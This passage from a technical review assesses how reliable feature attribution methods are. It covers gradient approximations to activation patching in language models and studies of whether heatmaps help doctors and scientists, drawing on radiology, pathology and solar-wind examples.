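| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP replaces the gradient with LRP's backward rules. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this as using a replacement model with the same forward pass but a different backward pass, which, for example, treats the scaling factor in each normalisation layer as a constant. RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models, with about the same amount of computation as attribution patching. But its correlations on Qwen2 7B, one of the two largest models tested, were only 0.55 to 0.62.

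Jafari and colleagues left IG out of that comparison but tested it on circuits made of sparse autoencoder features in Pythia 70M. The circuits RelP found for subject-verb agreement preserved about as much of the model's performance as those found by ten-step IG.

Estimates that are all twice too large still correlate perfectly with the true effects, so a high correlation doesn't rule out errors of scale. On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that attribution patching overestimated effects by about a factor of two, and that its scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects. Despite these errors, ranking connections by their scores recovered previously known circuits better overall across three tasks than a slower method based on activation patching.

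Good agreement in one model may not carry over to another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) patched the movement-generating parts of two robot-control models. Attribution patching closely tracked the true effects of these patches in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5.

### Where the gradient misleads

Nanda expected the approximation to work for small activations, such as the output of one head, and to fail for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. The evidence from GPT-2 Small fits this. In Jafari and colleagues' test, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.75 for the residual stream. Zhang and Wang split the residual stream at two layers into thousands of sparse autoencoder features, patched them one at a time, and found a correlation above 0.999.

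Gradients can greatly underestimate the effect of a patch when attention is saturated. An attention head computes the weight on each word by passing scores through a softmax, which is nearly flat when one word already has almost all the weight. With two words, a score difference of 6 gives the favoured word a weight of 0.998. If a patch reduces the difference to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a drop of about 0.50, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.015. To correct this, Kramár and colleagues recalculate the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the model, which takes less computation than two extra forward runs.

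Kramár and colleagues also found components whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels their indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If an estimate gets the direct effect right but puts the indirect effect at −0.99, the total is 0.01, so a 10% error in one part makes the component look ten times less important than it is. They reduce the problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

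The approximation can also be unreliable in early layers. Nanda found this at GPT-2 Small's first MLP layer, which works partly as an extension of the word embedding. Zhang and Wang found that curvature along the patch changed over 30 times faster in that model's first layer than in its middle layers. But this pattern was absent in Gemma 2 2B, and the worst errors in Pythia 410M were in the middle layers.

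A common safeguard is to run activation patching on the components with the highest estimates. This catches components that only look important, but it can miss important ones with low estimates. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect on the IOI task. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so checking only the top 20 would have missed it. Zhang and Wang's curvature correction moved it up to 12th. They also flag estimates when the correction is large relative to the original estimate. In Pythia 410M, this flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

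*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses exact patches of some components to correct the estimates for the rest. Many components' errors on a single prompt have the same sign, so the method patches a small representative sample and adds the median error to all the unchecked estimates. With 256 exact patches per layer in Gemma 2 9B, this made the average error 17% to 26% lower than spending the same time checking the highest estimates. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most influential neurons, so checking the highest estimates was good enough for finding only those.

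### What the comparison prompt decides

For one prompt's prediction, a gradient estimate can match activation patching perfectly and still explain something other than what the user wanted to know. The comparison prompt works like a baseline, so a component with the same activation on both prompts gets a score of zero from either method, just as a black pixel does with a black baseline. In Nanda's example, a name should come next in both prompts, so comparing them can't show how the model recognises this. To find components that track the order of the names, Nanda suggests a different comparison prompt that swaps John and Mary in the opening clause.

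In Wulff and Cangelosi's robot models, the effect of changing an instruction depended heavily on the kind of change. Reversing a direction, such as left to right, had a large effect, while using more abstract words or naming an object that wasn't there had relatively little. Someone who tested only the abstract wording might have concluded that the instruction hardly mattered.

The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Restoring an activation in the run with the wrong answer tests whether that activation is sufficient to produce the right answer, while replacing it in the run with the right answer tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can supply the name "Mary", each is sufficient but not necessary, as with the words in the spam filter that needed only one of them.

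Researchers must also choose an output measure, and in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2024) found little consensus on such choices. One measure is the difference between the scores for "Mary" and "John". It works like the contrastive attribution for the two sharks, so a head that raises both scores equally has no effect on this measure.

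## Studies of people and of use in medicine and science

Even an attribution that perfectly matches the model can be useless to the person reading it. To measure usefulness, researchers give people a task, such as predicting the model's output or catching its mistakes, and compare how well they do with different explanations or with none.

### Predicting what a model will do

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether more accurate heatmaps help people predict a classifier's decisions. Their 200 participants looked at curves made of random fluctuations with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added somewhere. The fluctuations produced bumps of similar size, so the added peak or valley was hard to find without help. A heatmap marked its location but not whether it was a peak or a valley. Participants classified 20 curves with feedback and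 then 20 without.

The researchers set the labels by rule and drew the heatmaps themselves instead of using a trained model. This let them shift the highlighted region sideways by an exact amount. Each participant saw heatmaps of only one quality level.

| Overlap with the true location | Average accuracy (guessing gives 0.5) | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 14 of 51 |
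| 85% | 0.625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 2 of 48 |

Accurate heatmaps helped some participants but not all. In the 100% group, some did very well while others stayed near chance, and in the two lowest groups nobody got more than 75% right. The difference between the 100% and 85% groups was too uncertain to interpret. No group worked without a heatmap, so the study doesn't show how much a poor heatmap helps or harms compared with none.

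Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only in the 100% group. This is a problem for studies that rely on ratings, such as *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), which asked 65 graduate students whether gradient maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification.

In studies of real attribution methods, automatic faithfulness scores have poorly predicted how much explanations help people. According to Baer and colleagues' review, Nguyen and co-authors found no relationship between such scores and how well people classified images with a model's help. Colin and co-authors had people predict a model's outputs from saliency maps and found no clear link either. On some of their datasets, people tended to predict less accurately with the explanations that had better scores. Kares and co-authors compared three methods on ImageNet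 and found that the best one depended on whether they used automatic scores, people's ratings or people's performance.

These studies don't prove that faithfulness is irrelevant, because the methods also differed in how cluttered their maps looked and often had similar scores. The experiment with curves suggests that large differences in accuracy matter and that some smaller ones don't. But it measured accuracy against a known answer, which isn't available for an ordinary model.

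### Doctors with annotated advice

The best recent evidence that visual explanations help doctors comes from *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), a trial in which 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each participant read every scan without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. With annotations, participants were less likely to reject correct predictions and made better diagnoses, especially in difficult cases with bleeding.

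*The Lancet Digital Health* later published the trial. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that correct annotated advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. A doctor who is right 70% of the time without AI would be right about 81% of the time with this advice. The improvement reflects both the prediction and the annotations, so it can't be attributed to the annotations alone. Participants did not read the scans significantly faster.

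Rejecting correct advice did more harm overall than following wrong advice, perhaps partly because the AI was right in 80% of cases, which gave participants four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to follow wrong advice. With a less accurate model, annotations that make advice more persuasive could do more harm than good. Neither account identifies the annotations as gradient maps, so the trial is better evidence for pointing to a suspected abnormality than for any attribution method.

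An earlier study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that annotations on correct advice improved the performance of physicians who were not radiologists by 5.66%. Radiologists improved by 3.41%, which could have been due to chance.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, 19 intensive-care physicians chose prescriptions in a simulation, before and after seeing an AI recommendation with four types of explanation. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they didn't pay noticeably more attention to the explanations. They also didn't look longer at explanations they rated as more useful. The study was small, and where people look is an imperfect guide to what they use. But the results don't support the hope that doctors will turn to an explanation when a recommendation seems wrong.

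Doctors may also differ in how they respond to explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues gave clinicians explanations based on typical examples as the clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy from images. Trust, reliance and performance varied between clinicians.

### Where heatmaps point in medical images

A doctor can use a heatmap to spot an error only if wrong predictions tend to come with odd-looking maps. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with two networks trained on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the US. They applied the networks to new X-rays from that hospital, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

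For 520 abnormalities that radiologists had outlined at Stanford, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a transformer. Other radiologists, who each marked one point, placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time. The convolutional network's maps located an enlarged heart in 96% of cases at the NIH, but a thickened lung lining in only 5% of cases in Hanoi.

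Overlap with an expert's marks measures a map's plausibility, not its faithfulness, because the marks show where the disease is, which may not be where the network found its evidence. A network might recognise a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it, much as the horse classifier relied on a watermark, and a faithful map would then miss the radiologist's outline. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) likewise warns that such scores can penalise a faithful map when a classifier uses an object's surroundings. A low hit rate could therefore mean either that the map is unfaithful or that the network relies on evidence outside the marked area.

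Even so, plausibility would be useful if it separated right predictions from wrong ones. Chapagai and his co-authors measured it as

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If the chest covers 60% of an image and receives 90% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.5. The table shows how often a correct positive finding by the convolutional network scored higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The second row uses the network's confidence, measured as the distance of its output from the decision threshold.

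| Score | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the Grad-CAM map on the chest, $E$ | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Network's confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

Confidence predicted errors only modestly well, but it did better than the maps at every site. Adding $E$ to an error detector tuned at the NIH made almost no difference there and made the detector worse for this network in Hanoi. The detector had learned that findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be right. SHAP values computed with expected gradients, the version of IG that averages over baselines, showed the same reversal, with a score of 0.454 at the NIH and 0.556 in Hanoi.

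The design of the convolutional network helps explain why a wrong finding can have a convincing map. Before Grad-CAM discards negative values, the map $M$ satisfies

$$\sum_{u,v} M(u,v) = HW\,(z - b)$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the map's height and width, $z$ is the class score and $b$ is a constant. The map spreads the score over the image, much as completeness requires of IG. A confident false alarm therefore has a strong map, and the misleading evidence is usually in the chest, just as real disease would be. The maps also changed when the researchers randomized the network's weights, so they passed the standard sanity check and were still almost no help in finding errors.

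Chapagai and colleagues did not test the maps on radiologists, who might notice more than how much of the attribution lies in the chest. But a doctor reassured by a highlight over the lungs relies on much the same information as $E$.

### Disagreement among tools in pathology

The choice of explanation method also affects what a doctor sees. Costa da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, compared five kinds of heatmap for three networks that detect breast cancer in lymph-node tissue. The overlap column covers only the most accurate network and gives the area shared by the heatmap and the pathologists' marks, divided by the total area that either covers. The last column covers all three networks and gives the average drop in the predicted probability as the top-ranked pixels are replaced.

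| Method | Overlap with pathologists' marks | Drop in removal test |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME, average of three ways of dividing the image | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

DeepSHAP came third on overlap but first on the removal test, so the most plausible maps were not the most faithful by that test. Average agreement between pairs of methods ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 on the Dice score. When two highlighted areas are the same size, this score is the fraction of each that the other also covers, so a pathologist who switched tools could see almost half of the highlighted area change.

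Costa da Silva suggests placing more trust in regions that several methods highlight. This is a reasonable way to choose where to look first, but methods can agree because they share a bias. The overlap scores also include only cancer images that the networks classified correctly, so they don't show what the maps look like when a network is wrong. Costa da Silva says a study with pathologists is necessary before anyone uses these tools in a clinic.

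### A hypothesis from solar wind

Scientists can use attributions differently, because they can follow up an attribution with another test. In *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions*, a network uses 11 quantities based on spacecraft data to detect where fast solar wind runs into slower wind. Experts recognise these regions mainly by their high density and strong magnetic field. IG gave these two inputs the largest shares of the total attribution, 24.3% and 21.6%. It also gave 7.4% to the wind's east–west angle and 6.2% to its sideways speed, which suggested that sideways deflection is a consistent feature of these regions.

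To check this, the researchers lined up 676 events at the boundary between slow and fast wind and averaged the measurements. Around the boundary, the angle shifted by 2 to 3 degrees and the sideways speed changed by 10 to 20 kilometres per second. These averages don't depend on the network or on IG, so they are good evidence that the deflection is real. The shifts also show that the two inputs are not just suppressor variables, which would not have changed consistently at the boundary.

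Observers had reported the deflection as early as 1978, and simulations had reproduced it, so IG drew attention to a known but neglected feature. The averages also don't show how much the network relies on the deflection. Replacing those two inputs and rerunning the network would test that more directly.

### Would test inputs reveal as much?

Sceptics argue that attributions reveal little that people couldn't learn by running the model on test inputs and noting which features go with which outputs. Each attribution describes one input, so it is also a poor guide to how the model will treat unfamiliar ones. The solar-wind example partly supports the sceptics, since simple averages showed the deflection without any network.

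The chest X-rays support them more strongly. The convolutional network detected only 0.8% of cases of fluid in the lungs at Stanford, compared with 42.4% at the NIH, because the old decision threshold didn't suit the new images. Labelled X-rays from Stanford were enough to reveal this. Heatmaps for the network's positive findings would not have revealed it, because the problem was in the cases the network missed.

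In *Feature salience* (2026), attributions highlighted watermarks about equally whether or not training had made the watermarks informative, so a highlighted watermark was poor evidence that the model had learned to use it. This casts doubt on using attributions to find spurious cues that nobody thought to test, which might seem to be their most valuable use.

Casper and co-authors (2023) tested 16 attribution methods on image classifiers with planted backdoors. Only occlusion consistently matched a map of the trigger better than a blank map did. However, their measure, the average difference per pixel, can score a useful map worse than a blank one. If the trigger covers 4% of the image, a blank map has an error of 0.04. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but has a faint value of 0.05 everywhere else has an error of 0.048, even though a person would find the trigger at once.

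Defenders reply that attributions take little computation and help researchers decide which tests to run. This argument is strongest in genomics, where there are too many possible tests to run them all. Testing all three alternatives to each base in a 10,000-base stretch of DNA takes 30,000 model runs, while IG with 100 steps takes 100 gradient calculations. *Transformer models in genomics*, a review, describes direct mutation tests as the closest to what a laboratory experiment would measure, but says they require a lot of computation for a whole genome.

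*Machine-guided design of cell-type-targeting cis-regulatory elements* used a version of IG to score how much each base contributes to a model's predictions for DNA that controls genes. Ordinary IG would give the model mixtures of bases, such as half an A and half a G, which don't exist in DNA. The adapted method samples complete sequences at every step, so the model only receives sequences that could exist.

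Attributions have also helped people find a language model's mistakes. Ziegler and co-authors (2022) used them to show which words most influenced a text classifier, which helped people edit texts until the classifier got them wrong. This took a lot of human effort and found only failures close to the original texts, but unlike a fixed test set, it produced new test inputs.

The sceptics are right about a doctor with one patient and one heatmap, who usually has no way to check the map. The defence of attribution is stronger for researchers who can test hypotheses drawn from it, though they first need to check that the attributions are stable. *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code* warns that attributions can change with a network's starting weights even when its predictions are equally good, as they did for the cancer-gene classifier. Researchers can train several networks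 and keep only the DNA bases that score highly in most of them. This takes more computation but costs much less than testing the wrong bases in a laboratory.
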